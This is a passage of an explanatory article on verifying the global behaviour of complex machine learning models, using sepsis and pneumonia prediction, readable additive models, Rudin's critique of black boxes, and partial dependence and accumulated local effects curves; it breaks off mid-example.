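# Global behaviour of complex machine learning models and the verification of deployed systems

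## What global behaviour means and why deployment depends on it

A machine learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples, unlike a conventional program, which somebody wrote step by step. The model takes an input, such as a patient's test results, and returns an output, such as a risk score. Its *global behaviour* is how it responds across its whole range of intended use, not just to one input. A person can often work this out for a small model by reading it. A *complex model*, such as a deep neural network or a large ensemble of decision trees, has too many interacting parts for that. Researchers can often explain why a complex model gave a particular answer, but nobody can yet give a short, true account of how it behaves on every input it may receive. People therefore have to decide without such an account whether to deploy it.

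In December 2022, two emergency departments at UC San Diego began using COMPOSER, a neural network that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every hour, the network uses a patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and medication to score the risk that sepsis will set in within four hours. When the score crosses a threshold, the nurse who opens the patient's chart sees an alert with the top reasons for it (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024, *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*). That list is a *local explanation*, an account of why a model gave one particular output. The nurse can compare it with the patient's condition and decide whether to call a doctor.

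The hospital instead needs to know whether the score is safe to act on for every future patient. Explanations of individual alerts, however many, do not answer this, but outcome data partly do. Boussina and colleagues studied 6,217 septic patients from before and after the launch and found that 9.5 percent died in hospital once the alerts were running, against an expected 11.4 percent without them. This is encouraging, but the study was not randomised, so part of the fall may have other causes, and the fall was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals. The result is also an average, and it covers only patients who had sepsis. Earlier work had found that only about one alert in five was correct at the chosen sensitivity, and the study did not measure harm to patients who turned out not to have sepsis, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics.

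### Making the terms exact

A *global explanation* is an account of a model that is meant to hold over its whole range of use. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, give local and global explanations a common formal definition. Let *f* be the function that the complex model computes, and take some family of readable models, such as lists of logical rules. For a readable model *T* and a region *A* of possible inputs, let L(*T*, *f*, *A*) measure how badly the outputs of *T* match those of *f* on *A*, and let Ω(*T*) measure how complicated *T* is. Then *T* explains *f* on *A* if

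L(*T*, *f*, *A*) ≤ inf L(*T′*, *f*, *A*) + ε, and Ω(*T*) ≤ κ.

*T* must come within a tolerance ε of the best match any member *T′* of the family can achieve, and stay under a complexity limit κ. The definitions of local and global explanations differ only in *A*, which is a small ball around one input for a local explanation and the region where people intend to use the model for a global one.

The difficulty comes from enlarging *A*. A few rules may match *f* closely on a small ball, but *f* may do many different things over the whole region. If the family is rich enough to contain a good match, that match may well be too complicated to pass the limit, and then no explanation exists. If the family contains only simple models, some member will pass both conditions but may still disagree with *f* a great deal, because the inequality only requires a match close to the best in the family. So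 anyone who receives a global explanation also needs to know its *fidelity*, meaning how closely it matches *f*.

The complexity limit is low. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) cites psychological research that people can typically keep track of only four or five interacting variables. Even five variables with ten possible values each give 100,000 combinations.

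The model's *operating domain* also matters. This is the set of situations in which people intend to use the model, together with how often each occurs. It is far smaller than the set of inputs the model can accept. For example, a model that takes greyscale images of 256 by 256 pixels will accept any pattern of pixels, and nearly all such patterns look like static. The operating domain can still include unexpected situations, such as a fly on the camera lens.

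How often each situation occurs matters as much as which situations occur. A sepsis model might catch 60 percent of septic patients and wrongly flag 6 percent of everyone else. In a hospital where 3.5 percent of patients have sepsis, about 27 percent of its alerts would be right. In a hospital where 1.8 percent do, only about 15 percent would be right, even though the model is the same.

Any claim that a model is good or safe must therefore specify the system in which it is used. A model is *fit for purpose* when it performs adequately for a stated use within a particular system, so it can be fit in one system and unfit in another. *Verification* means producing evidence that a model meets its stated requirements on inputs absent from its training data.

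### The lifecycle and its two linked gaps

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, a survey by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), gives the most systematic account of where this evidence has to come from. It focuses on safety-critical systems, such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, and divides the life of a model into four stages.

In *data management*, engineers collect, clean, label and analyse data, and set aside a verification set that the training team does not use. The data must suit the place where the model will be used, so a collection of German road signs is unsuitable for a car on British roads. In *model learning*, engineers choose a type of model and train it to reduce its errors on the training data. In *model verification*, they test the model on the verification set, and may also try to prove mathematically that it has certain properties. In *model deployment*,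 they build the model into a working system, monitor it and update it. If the model fails verification, engineers return to an earlier stage. The journal version of the survey describes the whole process as a spiral.

Ashmore and colleagues list 35 open challenges across the stages. Two of them concern global behaviour, and both fall under model learning. ML09 is that existing global methods do not provide "contextually relevant insights" that help a person understand a complex model, meaning insights in terms of patients or roads rather than parameters. ML10 is the lack of any systematic way to infer global properties of a model from local cases.

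ML09 and ML10 belong together because solving ML10 would offer a way to solve ML09. Local explanations are plentiful, and a sound method of combining them would give a global explanation.

A loan example from Koriche and Bounia shows why adding up local explanations is hard. A model refuses an applicant whose debts are low but whose income is below its threshold. Income is a good local explanation, since the model would probably refuse anyone else with that income too. Suppose that half of all applicants have a high income, that half have low debt, independently of income, and that the model approves only people with both. For a low-income applicant, income settles the decision. For a high-income applicant, the decision depends on debt, so the odds of approval are even. Koriche and Bounia score a set of features globally by averaging, over all applicants, the chance that another applicant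 with the same values for those features gets the same decision. Income alone scores 0.75. Someone who had seen only explanations of refused low-income applicants would have scored it 1. This mistake is easy to catch with two features, but with several hundred, nobody knows in general which local cases to collect or how widely each one applies.

Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2021) kept both challenges unchanged in the journal version of their survey, but added that these challenges arise because the size and structure of complex models make it impossible for a human to form a mental model of how they work. In November 2026, Koriche and Bounia still described interpreting the predictions of complex classifiers as a central challenge for the field.

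### Why a test score does not settle deployment

The record of sepsis prediction in American hospitals suggests that deployers need to understand a model's global behaviour even when it scores well on many test cases.

The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, an ensemble of decision trees, was in use at 731 hospitals by August 2025. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. The main measure was the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it; guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was respectable, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems. But the alert threshold needed to catch 60 percent of cases was a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare.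 With those thresholds, a patient with a score of 20 would set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. (Each system had tuned the model on its own past patients, so the four were using slightly different versions of it.) The evaluation also left out 30 percent of Michigan's encounters with sepsis, so the AUROC of 0.82 does not cover them. Those patients met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available, and the developer advises against relying on the model's scores at that point.

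A model's measured performance also depends on how its results are counted. A separate validation of the same model, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, reports 0.86 when it counts one result per hospital stay and 0.62 when it counts every prediction. On the second count, there were roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. Both figures are correct, but a hospital that saw only the first would expect the individual predictions to be more reliable than they are.

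Ashmore and colleagues set two relevant conditions for fitness. First, there must be confidence that performance in verification is representative of performance in use. Various things can undermine that, such as a change of computing hardware or distribution shift. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in use and those in the training and verification data. Second, there must be a way to confirm that the model's "internal behaviour is as designed".

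The second condition has a plain meaning for ordinary software, because a programmer worked to a design and an inspector can compare the program with it. Its meaning is less clear for a trained network, which has no such design. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms the network learns. *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), an article in Quanta Magazine, compares these developers to a gardener who has watered and weeded around a tomato plant but cannot say how it works.

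The phrase can also be read more weakly. A deployer can confirm that the running model is the one that passed verification and that the software around it is healthy. The built-in tests that Ashmore and colleagues suggest are of this kind: a watchdog timer checks that the program is still executing, and a behavioural monitor checks that it is not using too many of the machine's resources. They rightly call this a partial solution, because a model that had learned to ignore some class of patients would still pass both checks. One could also treat the training data as the design, since the data encode what the developers want, but they specify the wanted answer only for the cases they contain, and the hospital was asking about other cases.

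In the same passage Ashmore and colleagues carry ML09 over to deployment, in a single sentence that calls the challenge relevant there as well. The connection is tighter than that. With a true global account in hand, a deployer could compare the model's behaviour with the requirements directly, including on cases that no test had covered. Without one, the deployer has to argue from the cases tested to all the rest. (Whether a deployer needs understanding at all, given enough other evidence, is a further dispute; by 2021 Ashmore and colleagues had themselves softened "must be explainable" to "may be necessary".)

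### Predicting, knowing how, and telling someone else

Understanding a model can mean being able to predict what it will do, knowing how it does it, or being able to explain either to another person. These are often conflated, but a person can have one without the others. A nurse who has seen a year of alerts may predict the next one fairly well and know nothing about neural networks. An engineer with the full list of parameters can trace every multiplication behind a score but may have no idea what score an unusual patient would get without running the network. A specialist who worked out the mechanism might need a thousand pages to describe it, and a hospital board could make little use of them.

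Ashmore and colleagues shift between the three. They describe global methods as allowing reasoning about all possible future outcomes, which is prediction. ML09 calls for an aid to human understanding, which means conveying something. The condition on internal behaviour concerns mechanism. Formal definitions differ in a similar way. Fossemò and colleagues require only that the outputs match, while in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) a global explanation should reflect the general reasoning behind the model's behaviour. A short list of rules could meet the first standard but fail the second if it produced the same outputs through different reasoning.

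Ward observes in *Interpretability requirements*, a guidance page from York's Assuring Autonomy programme, that developers generally need global explanations to foresee and correct bad behaviour, while end users need local ones. Needs also differ between projects that must explain accidents afterwards and projects that must prevent them entirely.

Whatever the purpose, somebody has to check that an explanation serves it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and they object that researchers had mostly been content to know it when they saw it. They propose three ways to evaluate it:

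- *Application-grounded* evaluation puts the explanation in front of real users doing the real task. For a sepsis model, clinicians would work with and without it, and the experimenter would count how many of the model's errors they caught.
- *Human-grounded* evaluation uses simpler tasks, which lay people can often do. In forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and an input and must say what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct.
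- *Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses no people. It scores explanations by a formal stand-in for clarity, such as the depth of a decision tree.

The cost and the strength of the evidence both fall from the first to the last. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept formal stand-ins mainly where experiments with people have already validated them. Forward simulation comes closest to what the hospital wants, since it directly tests whether a person can predict the model. But it tests prediction only on the inputs the experimenter chooses, so a person could score well on ordinary patients while being wrong about every rare one. It also doesn't test whether the explanation describes the mechanism correctly.

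To confirm that a complex model is fit for purpose, evaluators therefore start by writing down what it has to do. They then gather evidence by describing its behaviour from outside, proving what they can, testing it, and inspecting its internal mechanisms. General-purpose language models need a separate assessment before release. Evaluators then check the running system and decide whether all this evidence is enough.

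## Writing down the requirements and choosing a model that can be read whole

Before anyone can test whether a model is "fit for purpose", someone has to break that phrase into claims that evidence could support or refute. Ashmore and colleagues call this step *requirement encoding* and define it as turning requirements into tests and mathematical properties. This requires people who know the application, because requirements usually leave much of their intent unstated, and people who know the type of model, because each type fails in its own ways.

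Take a score that predicts a pneumonia patient's risk of death from 46 inputs, such as age, temperature and blood test results. A hospital would use it to decide whom to admit and whom to send home with antibiotics. Its requirements fall into four kinds. (The thresholds below are only illustrations; doctors would have to set the real ones.)

| Kind of claim | What it constrains | Example for the pneumonia score | Evidence it needs |
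|---|---|---|---|
| *Universal claim* | Every input in a stated region | Anyone with a temperature above 41 °C and a diastolic blood pressure below 50 scores high enough for admission, whatever the other 44 values | A proof, or a reading of the whole model |
| *Rate claim* | How often something happens over the operating domain | Of the patients whom the score sends home, fewer than 1 in 100 die | Outcomes for a large sample of patients like those the hospital will see |
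| *Shape claim* | How the output changes as an input changes | All else equal, the score never falls as the breathing rate rises above 28 a minute | A curve that people can read, a proof, or many pairs of inputs that differ only in breathing rate |
| *Mechanism claim* | How the model computes its output | The score does not treat a missing blood test as a sign of health | Inspection of the computation itself |

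A model can satisfy one of these claims and violate another. Suppose a hospital uses the score to send 10,000 patients home and 50 of them die. The model satisfies the rate claim, but if one of the 50 had a temperature of 41.5 °C and very low blood pressure, it violates the universal claim. The mechanism claim can fail without reducing accuracy. Doctors tend not to order a blood test for patients who look well, so a missing result predicts survival, and a model that relies on it will predict accurately until the hospital changes its testing policy.

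According to the University of York's guidance page *Verification of the learned model*, evidence can come from running the model on test cases or from analysing it without running it. Running the model suits rate claims. It can also refute a universal or shape claim with a single counterexample, but it cannot establish such a claim unless there are few enough inputs to try them all.

### Requirements about things that are not inputs

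The universal, shape and mechanism claims in the table all refer to inputs that the pneumonia score receives, such as temperature or breathing rate. A camera gives a model only pixel values. A driver can understand the requirement "detect every pedestrian within ten metres", but no pixel stands for a pedestrian, so an engineer cannot specify the region of inputs where the model must answer yes. Ashmore and colleagues list mapping requirements to model features as an open challenge. Engineers can sometimes prove that a model's answer stays the same under any small change to the pixels, but this gives little information about which real changes the car can tolerate, because a real change such as fog alters many pixels by a large amount.

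In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) argue that requirements can be hard to write because the concepts in them are hard to define. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for automotive software, assumes that engineers can specify a component's safety requirements completely, but nobody can do this for a component that must recognise a "pedestrian". A standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs is almost certainly a pedestrian, but that rule misses a person in a wheelchair. Anything over eight feet tall is almost certainly not a pedestrian, but that rule doesn't distinguish pedestrians from the many other things under eight feet. The first rule also depends on "arm" and "leg", which have no definition in pixels either, a difficulty Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem.

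They recommend *partial specifications*, which constrain the model's answers without fully determining them. One useful type is an invariant. Let *F* be the classifier and let *g* shift an image one pixel to the right. Then the engineer can require that

F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image *I*.

This claim is universal and can be stated without defining a pedestrian. Other partial specifications use context (a figure in a shop window may be a mannequin) or known frequencies, such as the distribution of people's heights. Partial specifications are weaker than they look, because a classifier that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image satisfies the invariant.

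Engineers can sometimes replace a requirement with one that a conventional program can meet. For example, "detect obstacles within ten metres" covers pedestrians, and a conventional program can do it with radar and laser sensors. Salay and Czarnecki propose requiring engineers to check for such a substitute before they use machine learning. The obstacle requirement is no longer enough, however, if the car has to choose which of two obstacles to hit.

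Text raises the same problem, because a language model receives a string of words and word fragments, none of which measures honesty. An evaluator could ask for an invariant, such as the same factual answer to a reworded question, but a model could give the same false answer both times. An evaluator could also ask people to rate answers for honesty and set a rate claim on the ratings, but this would measure only what the raters can detect. In ordinary usage, an honest answer matches what the speaker believes, so the requirement is partly a mechanism claim, and no collection of answers can settle it.

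Salay and Czarnecki also calculated how much of ISO 26262 still applies when a model has no specification or can't be read, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. About half of the methods still apply to a readable model without a specification. If the model has a specification but is unreadable, 97 percent of the testing methods still apply, but only 26 percent of the methods for checking a design by inspection and analysis do. A team that wants more than test results therefore has good reason to ask whether a readable model would perform well enough.

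### Models made of curves

A *generalized additive model* is one of the most accurate types of model that people can still read. In the version with pairs of inputs, known as a GA²M, the prediction is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j).

For the pneumonia score, *y* is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[*y*] is the probability of death. The function *g* converts this probability *p* into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), a scale on which contributions can be added. β₀ is a constant. Each f_i is a curve showing the contribution of one input, and each f_ij is a heat map showing the extra contribution of two inputs together. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no heat maps.

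Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, built such a model from the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 10.86 percent died. They trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. They first fitted the single-input curves, using many small decision trees, and then searched for pairs of inputs that explained the remaining errors. They kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the model had 56 terms in all. They repeated the training on 100 random resamples of the data and used the spread of the results to calculate error bars for each curve.

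To read the model, a doctor starts from the baseline, about −2.2 on the log-odds scale, which corresponds to a 10 percent risk. A fever above 41.5 °C adds at least one point, and one point raises the total to −1.2, or a risk of 23 percent. The age curve is flat at −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. The odds of death at 86 are therefore nearly double those at 50, if nothing else changes.

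An expert can edit the model using the same graphs. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't change the average prediction. The expert can also redraw part of a curve by hand.

### The asthma rule

The data came from a mid-1990s project that compared methods for predicting pneumonia deaths. One method learned explicit rules, including a rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic pneumonia patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

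A hospital that used this rule to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that had made asthmatic patients look safe. The records show how likely a patient is to die given the care hospitals usually provide, but the hospital needs to know that risk if it sends the patient home. The two risks may be close for many patients, but they differ greatly for asthmatic patients.

Held-out accuracy could not reveal this problem, because the test patients came from the same records. Asthmatic patients in the test set had also received intensive care and survived just as often as those in the training set. The rule therefore made predictions on the test set more accurate, and a model that treated asthma as dangerous would have tended to score worse. More test patients would not have helped. In a talk, Caruana (2017) imagined a model with an AUROC of 0.95, trained on a million patients,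 and said it would not be safe to use on real patients until a human expert could understand and edit it.

A team could have caught the asthma rule in an unreadable model, but only if somebody had thought to check asthma. The rule is a shape claim, so the team could have tested it by switching asthma from "no" to "yes" in each record and seeing whether the predicted risk fell. The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, and the researchers knew several ways to correct them for asthma. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive care. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but in a single weight that they could change by hand.

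Two decades later, the additive model gave up very little accuracy to be readable. Its AUROC was 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two large ensembles of decision trees. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, which would put them roughly level with the additive model. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 abstract, also describes the additive model as matching the best of them.

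The model had learned the asthma pattern again, and this time anyone looking at the graph could see it. The graphs also showed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because those patients also get earlier and more aggressive treatment. The model gave a lower risk to patients with no result for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, so it would violate the mechanism claim in the table. The heart rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and Caruana and colleagues found that the data had no patients in that range because the records had coded every normal heart rate as zero.

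A curve shows what the model computes, but not why the data look as they do. The age curve jumps at 67, which might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance, and again at 86, which might be an accident of the sample. Caruana and colleagues leave both questions open. The records also cannot show how much asthma *should* raise the risk for patients at home, so a doctor has to judge what value the edited curve should take. Deleting the asthma curve instead may leave some of the same pattern in the curves for wheezing or chronic lung disease, because related inputs share their effects.

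### Rudin's argument and the replies to it

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions call for a readable model rather than a complex one with a separate explanation. An explanation that matched the complex model everywhere would be equivalent to it and could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If the explanation agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, someone facing a particular decision cannot tell whether it falls in the other 10 percent. Even an explanation that always gave the same outputs might rely on different variables. For example, a rule based on race can imitate quite well a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, because race is correlated with both.

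This is a strong objection to *surrogate models*, simple models trained to imitate complex ones, but it does not rule out every global statement about a complex model. For example, "The score never falls as the breathing rate rises" may be true of a neural network for every input, even though the statement is much simpler than the network and leaves most of the network's behaviour undescribed.

Rudin's other main claim is that readable models need not be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful variables, as in a table of patient measurements. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms run on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1 percent in accuracy. Interpretable results helped the team correct errors in the data, which improved accuracy much more than changing the algorithm did. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring competition asked for a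 black box with an explanation, but a readable additive model performed just as well.

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict rearrest. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If one entry in a hundred were mistyped, about 73 percent of questionnaires would contain at least one mistake. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules based on age, sex and number of past offences had false positive and false negative rates similar to those of COMPAS. But the example illustrates secrecy more than complexity, because, as Rudin acknowledges, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could read it if the company published it.

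Rudin argues that accurate models can also be readable because limited data usually leave many different models about equally accurate. If this group, which Rudin calls the *Rashomon set*, is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. The argument is plausible for a dataset of a few thousand patients with noisy outcomes. It is weaker where data are abundant and the answer depends on complicated combinations of inputs, because fewer simple models would then be nearly as accurate as the best one.

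Rudin proposes that regulators ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder proposal would only require organisations to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

Rudin also considers several objections. Companies earn money from secret models, and Rudin sees no solution except policy. Readable models take more computing and expertise to build, but in a high-stakes setting a flawed model is worse than the extra work. Some people believe that black boxes find hidden patterns. Rudin replies that a well-designed readable model might find the same ones, but that is only a possibility, and Ashmore and colleagues say that restricting a model's complexity often reduces accuracy. Only comparisons on real data can show by how much.

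### How much accuracy a readable model costs

The comparisons from 2025 and 2026 point in different directions, mostly because the answer depends on the dataset.

*XNNTab* (2025) reports results on seven datasets using the macro F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and runs from 0 to 1. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and the best complex model 0.716. On another, the better of logistic regression and a decision tree scored 0.448 and the best complex model 0.638. A hospital could reasonably accept the first loss, but hardly the second. (XNNTab itself, a neural network designed to be readable, came within 0.02 of the best complex model on six of the seven datasets.)

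These readable models are old and simple, and additive models usually do better. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared several of them. On a dataset of health indicators for diabetes, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.825 and an additive model with pairs of inputs had 0.831, so the curves and heat maps added almost nothing. On a bicycle-hire dataset, the typical error fell from 142 for a linear model to 100 with single-input curves and 49 with pairs. Demand for bicycles depends heavily on combinations of inputs, so a model that treats each input separately misses a great deal. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) states that additive models generally remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but lose accuracy where many inputs interact at once.

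Complex models still rank highest in *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data, where neural networks and boosted trees took the top places and the best entries were ensembles of many tuned versions. *Position* (2026) describes such ensembling as essential for getting the most out of these models, but ensembling also makes them harder to read. But a leaderboard doesn't show whether the difference between models matters for a given use, and on the pneumonia data the best and worst models differed by 0.015.

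A team that wants a readable model also has to choose one. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets. When the task was to predict a quantity, boosted additive models and a method that searches for formulas were consistently the best. When the task was to sort cases into two classes, such as death or survival, no method was reliably best, and the dataset's characteristics did not help predict which one would be. So a hospital would have to try several methods on its own records, alongside a complex model. Rudin's milder proposal would require this comparison, which is a sensible default whether or not regulators adopt the proposal.

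Additive models also differ in how readable they are. Koike argues that the heat maps of standard GA²Ms are often so irregular that nobody can check them against expert knowledge. Koike's alternative, BAM, makes every term a single smooth hill or valley over two inputs. With 15 such terms, its error on the bicycle data was 66, worse than 49 but much better than 100. However, when Caruana and colleagues fitted smoother curves to the pneumonia data, the model lost detail that was probably real, and its accuracy fell towards that of logistic regression.

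### A clinical model explained from end to end

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) proposes a test for whether a model is readable, a label often given to models just because they belong to a familiar type. The test treats a model as a network of small calculations. For each part, someone must state in plain terms what it does and give evidence that the statement is true, such as a derivation or an experiment that removes the part. They must then do the same for every way in which the parts combine. The model passes if the statements cover all of it and the intended audience can understand them.

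They applied the test to PREDICT, which estimates the risk of a cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack or a stroke, within five years. About a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use it. Its developers fitted it to the records of 401,752 patients, with 12 inputs and three interactions between inputs. The formula is

risk = 1 − S₀^exp(η),

where S₀ is the chance that a reference patient goes five years without an event, and η adds up the contributions of the inputs. For women S₀ is 0.9832. Take a woman of 56 with average blood pressure and cholesterol, who has never smoked and is in the reference group for everything else. Her η is zero and her risk is 1.7 percent. Each extra year of age adds 0.0756, so at 66 her risk would be 3.5 percent. If she also smoked, it would be 6.5 percent.

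The full explanation has 12 statements about inputs, four about clinical groupings such as demographics and treatment, and one about the whole model. One statement deals with the reverse of the asthma problem. At average blood pressure, women who take blood pressure medication have a 40 percent higher rate of events in the model than women who do not, because doctors prescribe it to people who are already at higher risk. A doctor who compared a patient's score with and without the medication might conclude that she should stop taking it, and the explanation includes a warning against that conclusion. Merry and colleagues stress that their test covers only what the model does, so a model can pass it and still be wrong about the world.

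Even at this size, an explanation can contain mistakes. The statement on smoking says that former smokers keep a 15 to 25 percent higher risk, but the evidence printed beneath it gives 9 percent for women and 8 percent for men. An AI tool had drafted the explanation, and the three researchers had checked it against the original publications. The error is easy to find because the statement and its evidence are printed together, which is a good reason to use this format. The error also suggests that a hospital should have someone independent check the explanation, even when the model is simple.

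Merry and colleagues doubt that most dense neural networks could pass. A small network with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 units and 1 output has 336 connections, which form about 10¹⁰¹ possible subsets, and nothing in its structure indicates which subsets do a meaningful job. The number of subsets is not conclusive in itself, but dense networks lack a shortcut like the one used by the program that found the three rearrest rules. That program also faced far too many possibilities to list, and it found the best rule list in under a minute by eliminating most of them mathematically.

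### Where reading stops

A model can have a readable form and still be too large to understand as a whole. Merry and colleagues give the example of a linear regression with 10,000 inputs. Anyone can state what each input contributes and that the contributions add up, but this doesn't show the reader how the whole model behaves. Grouping the inputs would help if they fell into natural groups, as PREDICT's do, but automatically generated inputs may not.

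Caruana and colleagues encountered this limit in the same paper. They built a second additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 195,901 patients and 3,956 inputs. Its AUROC was within 0.001 of the best complex model's, but it had 4,456 terms, and the researchers examined only the six most important ones for each of three patients. These local explanations are exact, unlike a surrogate's, but the hospital still has to infer the whole model's behaviour from individual cases.

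Correlated inputs make such a model harder still to read. The four largest terms for one high-risk patient were the numbers of inpatient stays ever and in the last 12, six and three months. Each alone raises the odds of readmission by 24 to 37 percent, and together they triple the odds. Since a recent stay counts in all four, no single curve shows what one more stay does to the score. A reader can work this out with four overlapping inputs, but thousands of inputs may overlap in ways that nobody has listed.

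A single pixel in an image has no fixed meaning. An additive model of a 256 by 256 greyscale image would have 65,536 curves, each giving the effect of one pixel's brightness. Shifting the picture slightly would put every object on different pixels, so the curves would be useless for understanding how the model recognises pedestrians or tumours. Rudin agrees that a short list of inputs makes no sense for pixels and points instead to networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. Such a network might label a bird a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. Rudin reports that these networks are nearly as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. A person can follow the final step, in which the network adds up the resemblances, but nobody can read the deep network that computes each resemblance.

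Speech and written language have the same difficulty. One sound sample or word fragment means little alone, and a "not" can reverse the meaning of words that come much later in the sentence. Engineers can use a complex network to extract meaningful variables and feed them to a readable model. For example, a network could detect whether a chest X-ray shows fluid around the lung, which is one of the 46 inputs to the pneumonia score. The score would stay readable, but its reliability would depend on the network. Rudin cites a network built to detect pneumonia that had learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on some X-rays to label the type of machine.

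## Describing a complex model from its inputs and outputs

When no readable model is accurate enough, a team has to use a complex one. An evaluator can still run it on any input and record the output, which is all that most methods for describing complex models require. These methods are best suited to claims about the shape of the relationship between an input and the output, because an evaluator can change one input and see how the output changes.

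Suppose the pneumonia score is now a neural network, and the hospital wants to confirm that the score never falls as the breathing rate rises above 28 a minute. The simplest check is to take one patient's record, set the breathing rate to 28, 29, 30 and so on, leave the other 45 inputs unchanged, and plot the scores. *midr* (2025) calls this plot a *ceteris paribus curve* ("other things being equal"). The curve describes the model correctly for that patient, but it is hard to get from such curves to a statement about every patient.

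### Average curves

*Partial dependence*, which Friedman introduced in 2001, averages the curves. Let *x* be a value of input *j*, and let x_i,rest be patient *i*'s values for all the other inputs. With *n* patients,

PD_j(x) = (1/n) Σ_i f(x, x_i,rest).

To find the height of the curve at 30 breaths a minute, the computer sets every patient's breathing rate to 30, runs the model on all *n* altered records, and averages the results. It then does the same for the next value.

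Partial dependence curves go wrong when inputs are correlated. To find the height of the age curve at 90, the computer sets every patient's age to 90, including any who are pregnant. The training data contain no pregnant 90-year-olds, so the model's output for them may be close to arbitrary, but it counts as much as any other in the average. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) demonstrates the problem on 200 simulated cases in which two inputs were nearly equal and the correct answer was x₁ + x₂². A decision tree with 100 leaves fitted these data well, but its partial dependence curves were badly wrong at low values because they averaged in predictions for combinations that never occurred in the data, such as a low x₁ with a high x₂.

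If one instead averaged only over patients who really are about 90, the age curve would include the effects of other illnesses, because these patients have more of them than younger ones. When Apley tried this on the simulated data, the curves for the two inputs were almost the same, although one true effect is a straight line and the other a parabola.

Apley's own method, *accumulated local effects* (ALE), averages changes in the output instead of its level:

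1. Divide the range of the input into intervals that each contain about the same number of patients.
2. For each patient in an interval, run the model with the input at the top of the interval and again with it at the bottom, and subtract.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the one containing *x*, then shift the whole curve so that its mean is zero.

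As a formula,

ALE_j(x) = Σ_k (1/n_k) Σ_i [f(z_k, x_i,rest) − f(z_k−1, x_i,rest)] − constant.

The outer sum runs over the intervals up to the one containing *x*, and the inner sum runs over the n_k patients in interval *k*, which runs from z_{k−1} to z_k. No patient's age moves by more than the width of one interval, so the calculation never includes pregnant 90-year-olds. Each difference compares two copies of the same patient that differ only in age, so the effects of other illnesses cancel unless they interact with age. On the simulated data, the ALE curves were close to the true line and parabola.

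ALE also needs fewer runs of the model, 2*n* however many intervals there are, while partial dependence needs *n* runs for every point on the curve. For a 50-point curve on a census dataset of 30,162 people that Apley used, ALE would take about 60,000 runs and partial dependence about 1.5 million. ALE is still in use, and *BRP-GABLE* (2026) applies it with 20 intervals to a model of survival times.

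Even if an ALE curve rises steadily between 20 and 40 breaths a minute, an individual patient's score might not rise as much over that range. The change near 20 comes from patients who breathe at a fairly normal rate, while the change near 40 comes from patients who are already very ill.

### What the average hides

Take f = x₁·x₂, where x₂ is +1 in half of all cases and −1 in the other half, whatever the value of x₁. The partial dependence of x₁ is

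½(x₁ · 1) + ½(x₁ · (−1)) = 0

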